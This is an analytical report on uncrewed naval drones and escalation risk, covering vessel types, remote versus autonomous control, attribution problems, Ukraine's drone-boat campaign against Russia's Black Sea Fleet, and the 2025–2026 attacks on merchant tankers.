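# Uncrewed naval drones and escalation risks in maritime conflict

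## Naval drones, degrees of autonomy and kinds of escalation

A naval drone is a crewless vessel that a state or an armed group uses for military purposes, on or under the water. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, naval drones have sunk warships and set tankers on fire. Ukraine has used them against Russian ships, and Yemen's Houthi movement, an armed group, has used them against ships in the Red Sea. *Uncrewed maritime vessels* (Savitz, 2024) traces the idea back to fireships, which fleets packed with combustibles and let drift towards the enemy. Nikola Tesla built a radio-controlled boat in 1898, and German forces steered explosive boats at Allied shipping in the Second World War. The network that supports the boats is newer. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, stressed in 2025 that Ukraine's drones depend on satellite navigation, secure communications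 and targeting data from American and NATO surveillance.

*Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, a 2025 study by García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, identifies 60 military programmes to develop uncrewed vessels in 17 countries. They do not regard the list as complete. Savitz, who included civilian vessels, found more than 250 surface and 200 underwater types in production or development. García García and colleagues also verified 43 attacks by uncrewed vessels between 2019 and 2024, with one in 2019 and at least 22 in 2024. All but two took place in the Black Sea or the Red Sea. Surface vessels carried out nearly all the attacks, although most of the recent development programmes are for underwater vessels.

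### The main types

Savitz classifies naval drones by whether they keep continuous contact with the surface. Those that do, even if only a snorkel shows, are uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), or drone boats, and the rest are uncrewed underwater vessels (UUVs).

The most common drone boat in combat is the one-way attack drone, which carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it hits. It often looks like a kayak or a small speedboat and sits low in the water. The Houthis have converted ordinary speedboats and fishing boats into attack drones. Many surface drones can exceed 40 knots (74 kilometres an hour). The first hit does not have to sink the target. García García and colleagues point out that a ship that cannot move is easier to hit again.

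Other boats carry weapons and return to base. RSIS cites reports that Ukrainian boats with modified air-to-air missiles shot down two Russian Su-30SM fighters. The makers of China's 15-metre JARI claim it can launch torpedoes, rockets and missiles. These boats differ little from the expendable ones, since a navy can put a charge or a missile launcher on much the same hull.

Savitz classes uncrewed ships 12 to 50 metres long as medium and longer ones as large. The American Sea Hunter, a 42-metre prototype for tracking submarines, is medium, and the US Navy's Overlord ships, 60 to 90 metres long, are large. Their place in the fleet is still unsettled. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)*, the Navy merged its medium and large programmes in 2025 into one, the Modular Attack Surface Craft. In 2026, as the acquisition official Gassler told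 the Senate Armed Services Committee, the Navy cancelled the competition for that programme and turned to a "family" of medium vessels, which it means to buy from competing companies without paying for more prototypes.

Underwater drones range from torpedo-like tubes that one or two people can carry to Boeing's Orca, which is 2.6 metres in diameter and which its maker advertises for laying mines and hunting submarines. They are slow, usually travelling at a few kilometres an hour, and most run on batteries, which limit them to hours of operation unless they can surface to recharge. They are easier to hide than crewed submarines because they are far smaller and quieter, and they can reach cables and pipelines on the seabed.

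### One attack under three degrees of human involvement

Under remote control, a person steers the vessel and chooses the target over a data link. Under supervised autonomy, the vessel carries out a task itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy in attack, the vessel, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. These differences would matter, for example, if a navy sent a one-way attack drone boat at night against an enemy corvette (a small warship) 200 kilometres away, in waters that fishing boats and freighters also use.

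In every case, a commander orders the launch and sets limits on which ship or kind of ship the drone may attack, in which area, and until what hour. Under full autonomy in attack, people make no further decisions after that.

During the passage, an operator on shore steers a remote-controlled boat around waves and traffic by watching the camera picture. With either form of autonomy, software follows a chain of waypoints and avoids collisions. This alone does not make the boat an autonomous weapon, and treating it as though it did causes much confusion. The scale that Savitz takes from RAND, an American research organisation, runs from 0 (remote control) to 5 (autonomous in all conditions). Level 1 means following waypoints, level 2 adds collision avoidance and level 3 adds working out the best course to the target. These three levels describe only navigation, so a person may still choose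 what a level 3 boat attacks.

An uncrewed boat sent to attack a corvette detects three vessels near the end of its passage. Under remote control, an operator studies the images, compares them with the intelligence on the corvette and picks one. Under supervised autonomy, the software classifies the three vessels and marks the most likely target. It then either waits for a supervisor's approval or goes ahead unless the supervisor objects. The second arrangement is a much weaker safeguard, because a supervisor may fail to object only because they are busy with another boat. Under full autonomy in attack, the software compares the vessels with a stored profile and turns the boat towards the best match, with nobody in a position to notice if that match is a freighter.

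At 40 knots a boat covers the last two kilometres in a little over a minute and a half, which is all the time a supervisor has to see that something is wrong and abort. The corvette will probably be jamming the data link by then. A remotely controlled boat that loses its link is no longer under anyone's control, while a supervised boat follows a prewritten instruction to stop or carry on. If a person had already chosen the corvette and the software only holds the course, the boat behaves like a homing torpedo, and a person has still selected the target. If the software may choose a replacement target, the attack has become fully autonomous, perhaps without anyone intending it.

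Most of these choices are unavailable underwater. Radio travels only a few metres through seawater, while sound travels further but carries little data and gives away the vessel's position. Savitz concludes that nobody can remotely control a submerged drone unless a cable connects it to a ship or the shore. An untethered drone can surface briefly to report, or release small buoys that transmit after it has left, but a person has no dependable way to stop its attack in the last minutes. Human control therefore depends almost entirely on the commander's choice of target and area before launch.

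People appear to have steered most of the naval drones that have attacked ships so far. Past combat is therefore mainly evidence about remote control, and any conclusions about autonomy drawn from it are inferences. Navies have not settled how much authority to give the drones, which RSIS lists as an open question.

### Kinds of escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers important. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study, stresses that these lines are subjective. A side may not know the other's lines, and sometimes does not know its own until someone crosses one. The study also criticizes the usual image of escalation as a ladder, because people climb a ladder deliberately, while escalation can be accidental. It instead compares escalation to a treacherous mountainside, where a party can slip toward the worst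 outcome at the bottom.

An act can escalate a conflict vertically, horizontally or both. Vertical escalation is a rise in the violence used or in the value of the targets. The standard naval example is Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, when U-boats sank merchant ships without warning. Horizontal escalation is the spread of a conflict to new places or new parties. In April 1940, for example, Britain laid mines in the coastal waters of neutral Norway and Germany then invaded, bringing the country into the war.

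Those two terms describe what changes in an escalation, and two more describe how a conflict can escalate without anyone deciding that it should. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately does something without knowing that the other side will see it as an escalation. The best-known naval example is a hypothetical one that the political scientist Barry Posen described in the 1980s. He warned that in a conventional war in Europe, NATO would attack Soviet ballistic missile submarines in the Arctic as part of ordinary naval operations. Soviet leaders might interpret the losses as preparation for a nuclear first strike, and use their own nuclear weapons while they still could.

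Accidental escalation starts from an act nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken identity. In August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin fired for hours in the mistaken belief that the North Vietnamese were attacking them. The United States bombed North Vietnamese naval bases in response, and Congress authorised the use of force. The bombing was deliberate, however, and *Dangerous Thresholds* allows that a deliberate response to a false report falls into more than one category. Most real cases will also be hard to classify.

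Each kind of escalation calls for a different remedy. A state can deter an enemy who is thinking of escalating on purpose. An enemy who might escalate without realizing it needs to be told which actions the state would treat as escalation, because threats alone do not help. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, training and sensible rules of engagement, which are a state's orders to its forces on when and how they may use force. The remedies can also conflict, since forces on high alert to deter an attack are more likely to have an accident.

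Drones can contribute to any of these kinds of escalation. An operator who knowingly hits a neutral-flagged tanker without foreseeing how the flag state will react risks inadvertent escalation. If the drone's software misidentified the tanker as a naval supply ship and attacked it, any resulting escalation would be accidental.

### What attribution requires

Attribution means establishing who launched or ordered an attack, or supplied the weapon, with enough confidence to justify a response. After an attack at sea, investigators have to find out what hit the ship, where it came from, who controlled it, and whether a government ordered the attack or only supplied the weapon. Naval drones make several of these steps harder. An attacking drone has no reason to broadcast its identity and position over AIS, the radio system merchant ships use. It has no crew to capture and question, and a one-way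 attack drone destroys much of the evidence when it detonates.

Savitz nonetheless thinks the anonymity of naval drones is overrated. Wreckage can give forensic investigators plenty of evidence, and the software or a distant operator may not realise that somebody is about to seize the vessel until it is too late to scuttle it. However, García García and colleagues list naval drones that washed ashore in Indonesia, Romania, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, whose owners and purposes nobody has established.

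Public reports often do not establish even what hit a ship, which can mislead readers of news from 2026, when aerial drones carried out many of the attacks on ships. In July, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, whose brigades mainly operate aerial drones, claimed many hits on ships in the Sea of Azov; BlackSeaNews' *За вісім днів дрони урзили 105 російських суден в Азовському морі* gives a headline figure of 105 in eight days. A photo caption in gCaptain's *Ukraine Says It Hit More Oil and Dry-Cargo Ships in Sea of Azov* (2026) credits one such strike to "UAVs", meaning aerial drones. Three days later, gCaptain's *Ukraine Hit Two Large Russia-Linked Oil Tankers in Black Sea* (2026) attributed the attack to naval drones.

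Other reports from the same week leave the type of drone unclear. Pruchnicka (2026), in *Ukrainian Drones Hit 20 Russian Vessels in Black Sea*, repeats the Ukrainian commander's tally without saying whether the drones were aerial or naval. According to MarineLink's *Oil Tanker Attacked by Drone in the Black Sea* (2026), two drones set fire to the Nordic Zenith near a Russian port, but the terminal operator did not say what type they were or who was responsible. In October a tanker, the Yara J, caught fire in the territorial waters of Romania, a NATO member. According to Xinhua's *Tanker reportedly hit by drone off Romania, no injuries reported* (2026), the Romanian defence minister was still checking whether a drone was involved. If one was, the incident could be horizontal escalation or the result of a stray drone.

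### Two rival hypotheses

One view is that naval drones make crises less likely to escalate. When a state shoots down, rams or seizes a drone, no sailor is killed or captured, so the owner's government faces less pressure to retaliate and can treat the loss as financial. Savitz similarly proposes that NATO states could use drone boats built for ramming, with no explosives aboard, against ships that harass theirs. He sees little risk of escalation in this, though he admits that the other side would have to be convinced that the boats were unarmed.

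The rival view is that drones make attacks cheaper and easier to deny, and therefore more frequent. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, applies this view to the "gray zone", meaning hostile acts short of open war. A state that can harm a rival at little cost, and might not be identified, will be tempted to do it again and may eventually misjudge what the rival will tolerate. Baker offers this as a hypothesis, writing that drones do not inevitably bring escalation and that much depends on domestic politics and relations between the two states. The rise in attacks up to 2024 fits her account, but it is not proof that drones make states or armed groups readier to attack, because it took place largely in two conflicts that were already under way for other reasons.

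The view that drones calm conflicts and the view that they raise the risk of escalation are more compatible than they seem. The first concerns what happens when someone destroys a drone. It has little bearing on a drone that hits a crewed ship, where sailors can die as they would from a missile. Drones could also make each incident less likely to escalate while making incidents more frequent. If they halved the chance that any one incident set off a wider fight but tripled the number of incidents, the overall risk would rise by about half. Neither figure is known, which is a large part of why the disagreement continues.

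The defence analyst Michael Klare told Responsible Statecraft, an American online magazine, that officials who do not know where an adversary's uncrewed vessels are or what they are doing have to assume the worst, which makes the pace of a crisis harder to control. In the same article, Peter Asaro of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots doubted that autonomous vessels could tell civilian ships from military ones. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, counters such fears by noting that few wars have begun without political leaders' authorisation. This is a fair reply to the idea that machines could start a war by themselves, but it is less convincing for the Gulf of Tonkin, where leaders authorised bombing in response to an attack that had not taken place.

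## Ukraine's drone boats against the Russian Black Sea Fleet

Ukraine's campaign against the Black Sea Fleet is the longest test so far of how naval drones affect a war at sea. In February 2022 Russia had by far the stronger fleet. It blockaded Ukraine's ports and fired Kalibr cruise missiles from its ships at targets ashore, and Ukraine had almost no warships to stop it. Land-based missiles sank the fleet's flagship, the cruiser Moskva, in April 2022. Russian ships then stayed about 150 kilometres from the Ukrainian coast, and Ukraine built drone boats to reach them there.

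Most details of the campaign come from the Ukrainian services that operate the boats, and their figures sometimes conflict. Ukrinform's *MAGURA V5 drones hit 18 Russian vessels in 18 months* gives an early count by HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence service. In May 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine shows its latest 'ship-killer' Magura drone series to the public* (2025), HUR counted 17 targets, including aircraft. Losses that Russian sources or satellite images also show are much more certain than the totals.

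### The Starlink dispute

In June 2022 officers of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) put a Starlink terminal on a small motorboat and drove it around a reservoir. Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, let them steer a boat and watch its camera feed from hundreds of kilometres away. On the night of 16–17 September the SBU sent its first group of drone boats against Sevastopol, the fleet's main base in occupied Crimea. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Sea drones, Elon Musk, and high-precision missiles* (2024), five boats, each carrying 108 kilograms of TNT, were about 70 kilometres from the frigate Admiral Makarov when the operators lost the connection, and only two boats returned.

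Ukrainian accounts differ on why the Starlink link failed. A member of the team told Ukrainska Pravda that Musk had disabled the satellites, but the reporter writes elsewhere in the same article that Musk had refused to enable them in Crimea. Ukrainska Pravda's *Target and eliminate* (2024), published two months later, gives a third explanation, that Starlink did not work in Crimea because of sanctions.

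Musk wrote in September 2023 that Starlink had never been active around Crimea. He said government authorities made an emergency request for coverage as far as Sevastopol, which he refused because it would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk ordered engineers to switch off coverage during the raid, but later corrected this and accepted that the restriction was already in place. The boats' loss of contact at sea also fits the corrected version, since boats heading for Crimea would have lost the link when they left the covered area.

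Isaacson also reported that Musk feared a Russian nuclear response to an attack on Crimea. Ukraine carried out much the same attack six weeks later without provoking one. In the meantime, a company's policy had limited a Ukrainian naval operation. People in the Ukrainian command bunker recalled American officials saying they could not pressure a private firm.

### How an attack ran

The SBU and the company that had built the first boats stopped working together at the end of 2022. The SBU developed its own boat, the Sea Baby, while the company took its design, the Magura, to HUR. The Magura V5 is 5.5 metres long, can reach about 42 knots (78 kilometres an hour) and was designed to chase ships at sea. The Sea Baby carries a heavier charge, up to 850 kilograms, for attacking bridges and ships in harbour. Each boat costs roughly $250,000.

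Before a mission, intelligence officers identify the target's weak points. The operators work from Kyiv with two computers and a control panel, and a mission can take them a day or two. A HUR unit commander told reporters for Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025) that the boats lie so low in the water that a ship's radar usually detects them only within a few kilometres.

By early 2024 HUR was sending more than five boats against one ship. The first boats hit the engines to stop the ship, and the next ones hit the part that intelligence officers consider most vulnerable. If an explosion opens a hole in the hull, operators steer more boats into it. When attacking a harbour, they may detonate the lead boat to clear a barrier for the rest, or drive the boats over a floating boom at speed.

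Drone boat attacks depend on the data link between the boats and their operators. In May 2023, Magura drone boats travelled more than 500 kilometres to attack the reconnaissance ship Ivan Khurs about 120 kilometres from the Bosporus. When the boats were about a hundred metres from the ship, the operators lost the video feed and all control. They regained the connection and chased the ship for hours while its crew kept firing and some of the boats ran out of fuel. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, says that one boat eventually hit the ship, while Russia's defence ministry said the crew had destroyed them all.

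People also changed or declined targets during missions. On a mission to the Russian port of Novorossiysk in August 2023, SBU operators saw a tanker and asked whether they could attack it. The head of the mission told them not to touch tankers in neutral waters, because the world would call Ukrainians terrorists. The operators continued to the port, where they identified a warship on camera and hit it. This is good evidence that remote control can prevent escalation, but only if the person in charge wants to prevent it. Coordination between services was weaker. HUR told Ukrainska Pravda that operators from rival services had sat in one room and refused to tell each other their targets.

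### Ships, aircraft and a submarine

Ukraine returned to Sevastopol on the night of 28–29 October 2022 with seven boats and aerial drones. Ukrainska Pravda reports that one boat hit the Admiral Makarov and wrecked half its engines, and that another attacked the minesweeper Ivan Golubets. Russia admitted only minor damage to the minesweeper. The developers concluded that the boats needed larger charges. In the confusion, Russian coastal guns fired on the Makarov until its crew identified the ship. A similar mistake could have involved a neutral ship.

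On 17 July 2023 two Sea Baby drone boats damaged the Kerch bridge, which links Crimea to Russia, and killed two people in a car. In early August a lighter SBU boat, the Mamai, left the landing ship Olenegorsky Gornyak listing off Novorossiysk, and another damaged the Sig, a tanker that supplied the Russian military.

The first sinkings came after the boats began to attack in larger groups. HUR says Maguras sank two small landing craft off Crimea in November 2023. On the night of 31 January 2024 they sank the missile corvette Ivanovets near Lake Donuzlav in western Crimea, with about six hits from ten boats. On 14 February they sank the large landing ship Tsezar Kunikov off Alupka, on Crimea's southern coast. The operators had been hunting another ship in the convoy when the Kunikov came within reach. In early March five boats stopped and then sank the patrol ship Sergey Kotov near the Kerch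 Strait. The HUR commander recalled that the Kotov had manoeuvred among civilian vessels to shake off its pursuers, so a software error or a lost link could have killed civilians.

Russia then sent helicopters and fighters to hunt the boats, and HUR armed some of them with guns and air-to-air missiles. HUR says these boats shot down two Mi-8 helicopters and damaged a third on 31 December 2024. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian maritime drone shoots down Russian fighter jet in ‘historic strike’* (2025) reports HUR's claim that a boat destroyed an Su-30 fighter near Novorossiysk on 2 May 2025, and HUR later claimed a second. Russia's defence ministry did not comment, but Russian media reported that a merchant ship had rescued the crew of one fighter, which makes at least one loss fairly certain.

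The attack on a submarine is harder to judge. On 15 December 2025 the SBU published a video of an explosion beside a Kilo-class submarine at its berth in Novorossiysk. It said that the Sub Sea Baby, an underwater version of its boat, had done "critical damage". Russia's defence ministry, also quoted by Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025), acknowledged an attack by an underwater drone but said it had harmed no ship, submarine or crew. Both sides therefore agree that the drone reached the port. Three days later, Britain's defence ministry noted that the submarine, probably the Kolpino, had not moved, and considered serious damage likely. If so, this was the first successful attack on a submarine by an uncrewed underwater vessel. Nobody has published how the SBU controlled the drone, or whether anyone could have stopped it once it had dived.

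### Automation against jamming

Ukraine has responded to jamming mostly by adding more communication links to its boats. During the October 2022 raid, Russian jammers blocked satellite navigation in Sevastopol, and the commander of Ukraine's navy, who had grown up in the city, guided the boats through its bays using their camera feeds. Later boats carried several independent communication systems, so that another took over when one failed. The Magura's makers also list an autopilot and inertial and visual navigation, which should let a boat hold its course for a time without satellite signals or an operator.

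There is less evidence of automation in the attack itself. *Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum report, says that Maguras can surround a ship autonomously while people trigger the detonation. That would be supervised autonomy in manoeuvring, but the account is second-hand. In October 2025 the SBU presented a larger Sea Baby and advertised software that uses artificial intelligence to help tell friend from foe. The SBU did not say whether the software had chosen a target in combat, and no account of the attacks on warships describes a boat choosing its own target.

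Drone boats can still lose contact with their operators despite extra communication links. On 5 June 2026 a Ukrainian naval drone exploded in the port of Constanța in Romania. Ukraine's navy said Russian jamming had cut the operators' link to the boat. Romania did not treat the explosion as an attack, but that could have been much harder if the boat had drifted into a crowded quay. With greater autonomy, the boat might have turned back or sunk itself at sea, but it might equally have kept going towards the wrong ship.

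### Novorossiysk and the first duel

By 2026 Ukraine was attacking the fleet mainly in Novorossiysk, and naval drones were only one part of those attacks. PLITKA's open-source analysis *The Novorossiysk Trap* counts four strikes on the base between March and August. The largest, on 12 August, combined aerial drones, cruise missiles and what the Ukrainian general staff called strike systems launched from naval platforms. BlackSeaNews' *Сили оборони уразили чотири військові кораблі росіян у Новоросійську* reports the staff's claim that Ukraine hit four warships, including both of the fleet's remaining modern frigates. Satellite images appear to show serious damage, though Pro TV's *Nava amiral a Rusiei din Marea Neagră ar fi fost scoasă* (2026) notes that no government had officially confirmed the assessment. These sources do not show how much of the damage naval drones caused.

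The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An overnight Ukrainian blitz damages Russia’s Black Sea naval stronghold, Zelensky says* (2026) reports, citing the regional governor, that the strike also killed three people ashore, including an eight-year-old child, and wounded 24.

Russia had meanwhile built its own drone boats. In August 2025 one of them sank the Ukrainian reconnaissance ship Simferopol at the mouth of the Danube, killing at least two of the crew. The War Zone's *Russia Just Made Its First Successful Drone Boat Attack* (2025) cites Russian reports that radio range limited such boats, one type of which had a declared range of 100–200 kilometres. Russia has since extended the range with aerial drones that relay the signal. In October 2025 Ukraine's navy destroyed a Russian drone boat for the first time, near civilian shipping routes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian Navy destroys Russian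 naval drone for the first time* (2025).

On 12 September 2026 Ukraine's navy announced that one drone boat had sunk another for the first time. *World's First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian Sargan-3000 used a remotely operated heavy machine gun to sink a Russian Zafir, a small explosive boat much like the Magura. *The first USV duel* (Ozberk, 2026) leaves open whether the fight was planned or a chance encounter. Both sides expect to lose such boats, and Sutton considers the single loss insignificant in itself. No sailor was at risk, which makes the duel the clearest Black Sea example of the view that destroying drones is a low-stakes way to fight. It is weak evidence about a peacetime crisis, because Russia and Ukraine were already killing each other's sailors.

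### Russia's response to the Sevastopol raid

The Black Sea Grain Initiative, which the United Nations and Türkiye brokered in July 2022, let ships carry grain from three Ukrainian ports. On 29 October, within hours of the Sevastopol raid, Russia suspended its part in the deal. Its defence ministry said the attackers had targeted ships protecting the grain corridor, that some of the drone boats had travelled through the corridor, and that a civilian ship might have launched one of them. It also accused British naval specialists of training the attackers, which Britain denied. The United Nations replied that no ship taking part in the initiative had been in the corridor that night.

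Ships kept sailing without Russia's consent, and Russia returned to the deal on 2 November, saying that Ukraine had promised in writing not to use the corridor for military operations. The raid very probably caused the suspension, since Russia named it as the reason, acted the same day, and came back after a promise that addressed its complaint. Moscow may also have used the suspension to press for better terms, as it had been complaining about the deal for weeks.

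The link to Russia's missile strikes is weaker. On 31 October Russia fired dozens of cruise missiles at Ukrainian power and water systems. Putin said that this was partly a response to the raid and that Russia could have done more. But the campaign against the power grid had begun on 10 October, after a truck bomb damaged the Kerch bridge, and it continued all winter. The raid might have affected the date or size of the 31 October salvo, but it cannot explain the campaign.

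### Russia's response to the Kerch bridge attack

Ukrainian Sea Baby drone boats hit the Kerch Bridge before dawn on 17 July 2023, and Russia ended the grain deal later that day, but the attack was probably not the reason. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the two events were unrelated and that Putin had stated his position before the attack. His denial is fairly credible, because a government that wanted to justify leaving would have had good reason to blame the attack. Russia instead complained that other parties had not kept promises to ease its own food and fertiliser exports, such as by reconnecting its agricultural bank to the SWIFT payment system. The deal was due to expire that day anyway, and the Ukrainian minister who had signed it said Russia had been obstructing it for months.

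On the night of 17–18 July, Russia struck Odesa with missiles and aerial drones. Its defence ministry called this a "strike of retribution" against places where Ukraine prepared attacks with uncrewed boats and against a shipyard that built them. Russia then struck ports regularly, and by the end of 2023 it had destroyed or damaged nearly 180 port facilities, according to a Ukrainian deputy minister. The bridge attack probably explains when these regular strikes began better than why they continued. Grain terminals have no role in building drone boats, and Russia had already hit Odesa's port in July 2022, a day after signing the grain deal and before Ukraine had sent any drone boats to sea against the fleet.

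Russia also declared that it would treat ships bound for Ukrainian ports as possible carriers of military cargo. Ukraine answered with the August attacks on Novorossiysk, to show that Russia's ports were vulnerable too, and opened its own shipping corridor on 10 August. Russia gave up enforcing a blockade with ships, but it kept bombing the ports and began dropping mines into the corridor from aircraft, so Ukrainska Pravda's conclusion that Russia had to ease its pressure is only half right. Part of the corridor also ran along the coasts of Romania and Bulgaria, where attacking a ship would have meant fighting in a NATO member's waters.

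### Why the fleet moved

By early October 2023, satellite images showed Russia's main missile-carrying ships at Novorossiysk instead of Sevastopol. Ozberk credits drone boats with forcing the move, and RUSI's *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine’s Success in the Black Sea* argues that Ukraine could not have kept the fleet at bay without uncrewed vessels. PLITKA instead attributes the move to cruise missiles, which burned out a landing ship and a submarine in dry dock at Sevastopol on 13 September and hit the fleet's headquarters nine days later.

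The timing suggests that missiles did more than drone boats to drive the main ships away. Drone boats had already damaged several ships by then, but they did not sink any until November, after the main ships had left. They had more effect on what happened next. All three large ships they sank in early 2024 were at sea or at anchor around Crimea, away from the main harbour, so Russia could no longer safely use the waters around a base it had already partly abandoned. Ukraine's navy said that the last patrol ship left Crimea in July 2024, and HUR's commander said in December 2025 that the fleet had withdrawn to Novorossiysk and the Sea of Azov. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, credits a mix of long-range missiles, naval drones and precision strikes, and this explanation best fits the sequence of events.

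The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, estimates that over 20% of Russia's Black Sea Fleet has been destroyed or disabled, and other estimates reach 40%. Russia cannot easily bring in replacements because Türkiye has kept its straits closed to warships since February 2022.

### What Russia did not do

Russia summoned the British ambassador after the Sevastopol raid, but it did not attack the states it accused of helping Ukraine, use nuclear weapons, or send its fleet back to fight for the western Black Sea. Its most direct reply to the boats was a strike with Iskander ballistic missiles on a factory that made them. According to Ukrainska Pravda, the makers then moved production underground. Russia had responded similarly in April 2022, when it struck a plant near Kyiv that it said made anti-ship missiles, shortly after Ukrainian missiles sank the Moskva. This suggests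 that Russia cared more about the damage than about whether a boat or a missile caused it.

Several things besides the nature of drones could explain Russia's restraint. Russia was already fighting a full-scale war and bombing Ukrainian cities, so it had few new conventional targets to threaten. The Black Sea Fleet also has no ballistic missile submarines, which Russia keeps in the north and the Pacific, so sinking its ships did not endanger the country's nuclear deterrent in the way Posen feared for the Soviet Arctic. An attack on a fleet that has such submarines might provoke a much stronger response.

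Ukraine, too, faced some pressure to hold back. Partners warned its leaders before the 2023 attacks on Novorossiysk, a port that also exports Kazakh oil for American companies. In February 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the US State Department complained that attacks on the port were harming those companies' interests. Ukraine attacked the naval base there at least four more times in the next six months.

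## The drone war on merchant shipping in the Black Sea

Ukraine and Russia began threatening each other's merchant shipping in 2023, but mostly held back from attacking ships at sea until the end of 2025. Meduza's *Russia's war against Ukraine has turned the Black Sea* (2026) cites Financial Times figures that more than 570 ships came under attack between January and late October 2026. The campaign began with naval drone attacks on tankers. Aerial drones appear to have carried out most of the attacks since then, though the deadliest one used missiles.

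### The danger zones of 2023

In July 2023, Russia announced that it would treat ships bound for Ukraine as possible carriers of military cargo and the states whose flags they flew as parties to the war. It also declared parts of the north-western and south-eastern Black Sea temporarily dangerous for navigation. A day later, Ukraine issued almost the same warning to ships bound for Russian or occupied ports, and declared the north-eastern Black Sea and the Kerch Strait closed. In early August, Ukraine announced that six Russian ports, including Novorossiysk and Tuapse, would be a war-risk area from 23 August.

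The zones were hard to enforce. On 13 August a Russian patrol ship fired warning shots at the Sukru Okan, a Palau-flagged freighter on its way to the Danube, and landed an inspection team on it by helicopter before letting it sail on. Russia did not do this regularly, probably because its warships could no longer operate safely near the western coast. Ukraine had no warships to send, so it relied on drone boats to enforce its own zone. For two years the zones mainly raised insurance prices and worried shipowners. Risk Intelligence's *Northern Black Sea Weekly Intelligence Report* (2025) for 27 November still included annexes on mined areas, the Ukrainian corridor and an inspection area in the Kerch Strait.

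### Two tankers off the Turkish coast

The next day, the SBU's Sea Baby drone boats hit the tankers Kairos and Virat between 50 and 65 kilometres off Türkiye's northern coast. Both were sailing empty to Novorossiysk and belonged to the shadow fleet, tankers with obscure ownership or insurance that carry sanctioned oil. Prospect's *Ukraine’s Black Sea gamble* notes that they flew the Gambian flag and that their owners were tiny companies in China and Hong Kong. The Kairos caught fire and its 25 crew had to leave the ship. Drones hit the Virat again the following morning. The SBU claimed the attacks within hours.

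Ukraine may have been attacking shadow tankers for months by other means. RUSI lists six that suffered unexplained explosions in the first seven months of 2025, and at least 11 sunk or badly damaged over the whole year. Many security experts blame the explosions on limpet mines, which attach to a ship's hull, but nobody claimed responsibility for them. Drone boats let the SBU attack ships under way, and it publicly claimed those attacks, which a state that wanted to avoid a reaction would not have done.

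Türkiye reacted first because the attacks took place in its exclusive economic zone, where a coastal state controls fishing and minerals but ships of every country may pass. DW (2025) quotes the foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, calling the attacks "very scary". Daily Sabah's *Shipping insurance rates climb after Ukrainian tanker attacks* reports that President Erdoğan warned "all related sides". The Trump administration, by contrast, had not objected to the strikes and had sometimes approved sharing intelligence with Kyiv, American and Ukrainian officials told The Atlantic.

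On 2 December the tanker Midvolga 2, carrying sunflower oil from Russia to Georgia, reported a drone attack about 150 kilometres off Türkiye. The type of drone is uncertain. Ukraine denied involvement and accused Russia of staging the attack. Eight days later SBU naval drones hit a third shadow tanker, the Dashan.

Vladimir Putin threatened to step up strikes on Ukrainian ports and ships and, as a last resort, to cut Ukraine off from the sea. On 12 December a Russian attack, reportedly with an aerial drone, damaged the Turkish-owned Cenk T in the port of Chornomorsk. On 30 December, according to DW (2025), Russian drones attacked two Panama-flagged ships as they entered a Ukrainian port to load.

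Russia's threats make these attacks look like retaliation, but Russia was already attacking ships in Ukrainian ports before Ukraine hit the two tankers. Muravskyi (2025), in *Analysts have assessed Russian attacks on vessels in Black Sea*, gives a Ukrainian monitoring group's count of 11 Russian attacks on ships in Odesa region ports from January to September 2025, which damaged 13 civilian ships and a naval vessel. Andrii Ryzhenko, a former deputy chief of staff of Ukraine's navy, told reporters that Russia was unlikely to attack ships in Turkish, Bulgarian or Romanian territorial waters, because that would amount to attacking NATO territory (The Express Tribune).

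### The mass strikes of July 2026

Russia was still attacking ships off Ukraine in early summer, including on 22 June (The Maritime Executive, *Egyptian Seafarer Killed as Russian Drones Hit Three Ships off Ukraine*). From 6 July, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces began hitting ships in the Sea of Azov in numbers that neither side had attempted before, using one-way aerial drones rather than uncrewed boats. *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) from ACLED, which records political violence, says that most of the targets were Russian tankers and foreign-flagged tankers from the shadow fleet. The drones also struck tugboats, cargo ships and ferries, and an attack on 10 July killed a tanker's crew member.

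Ukraine mainly wanted to cut Russia's oil revenue. Its drones had damaged so many refineries that Russia was exporting the crude it could no longer process, so Ukraine began targeting the tankers that carried it. Over 20% of Russia's seaborne crude exports go through the Black Sea, according to gCaptain. Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, extended the operation there in mid-July and claimed to have hit 20 vessels in one night. Pruchnicka reports that 17 of them were oil tankers.

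Attacks soon spread beyond the shadow fleet. On 7 July a drone hit the Yasa Polaris, a four-year-old tanker chartered by the American oil company Chevron, as it drifted empty near the Caspian Pipeline Consortium (CPC) terminal outside Novorossiysk. The terminal ships about 80% of Kazakhstan's oil exports. MarineLink's *Chevron Oil Tanker Hit by Drone in Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2026) reports that the ship's managers saw no damage to the hull and that Ukraine did not comment. The attack on the Nordic Zenith, which ExxonMobil had chartered to load at the terminal, followed ten days later. Thirteen of its crew left and nine chose to stay aboard, according to MarineLink. Nobody has said what type of drone hit either ship.

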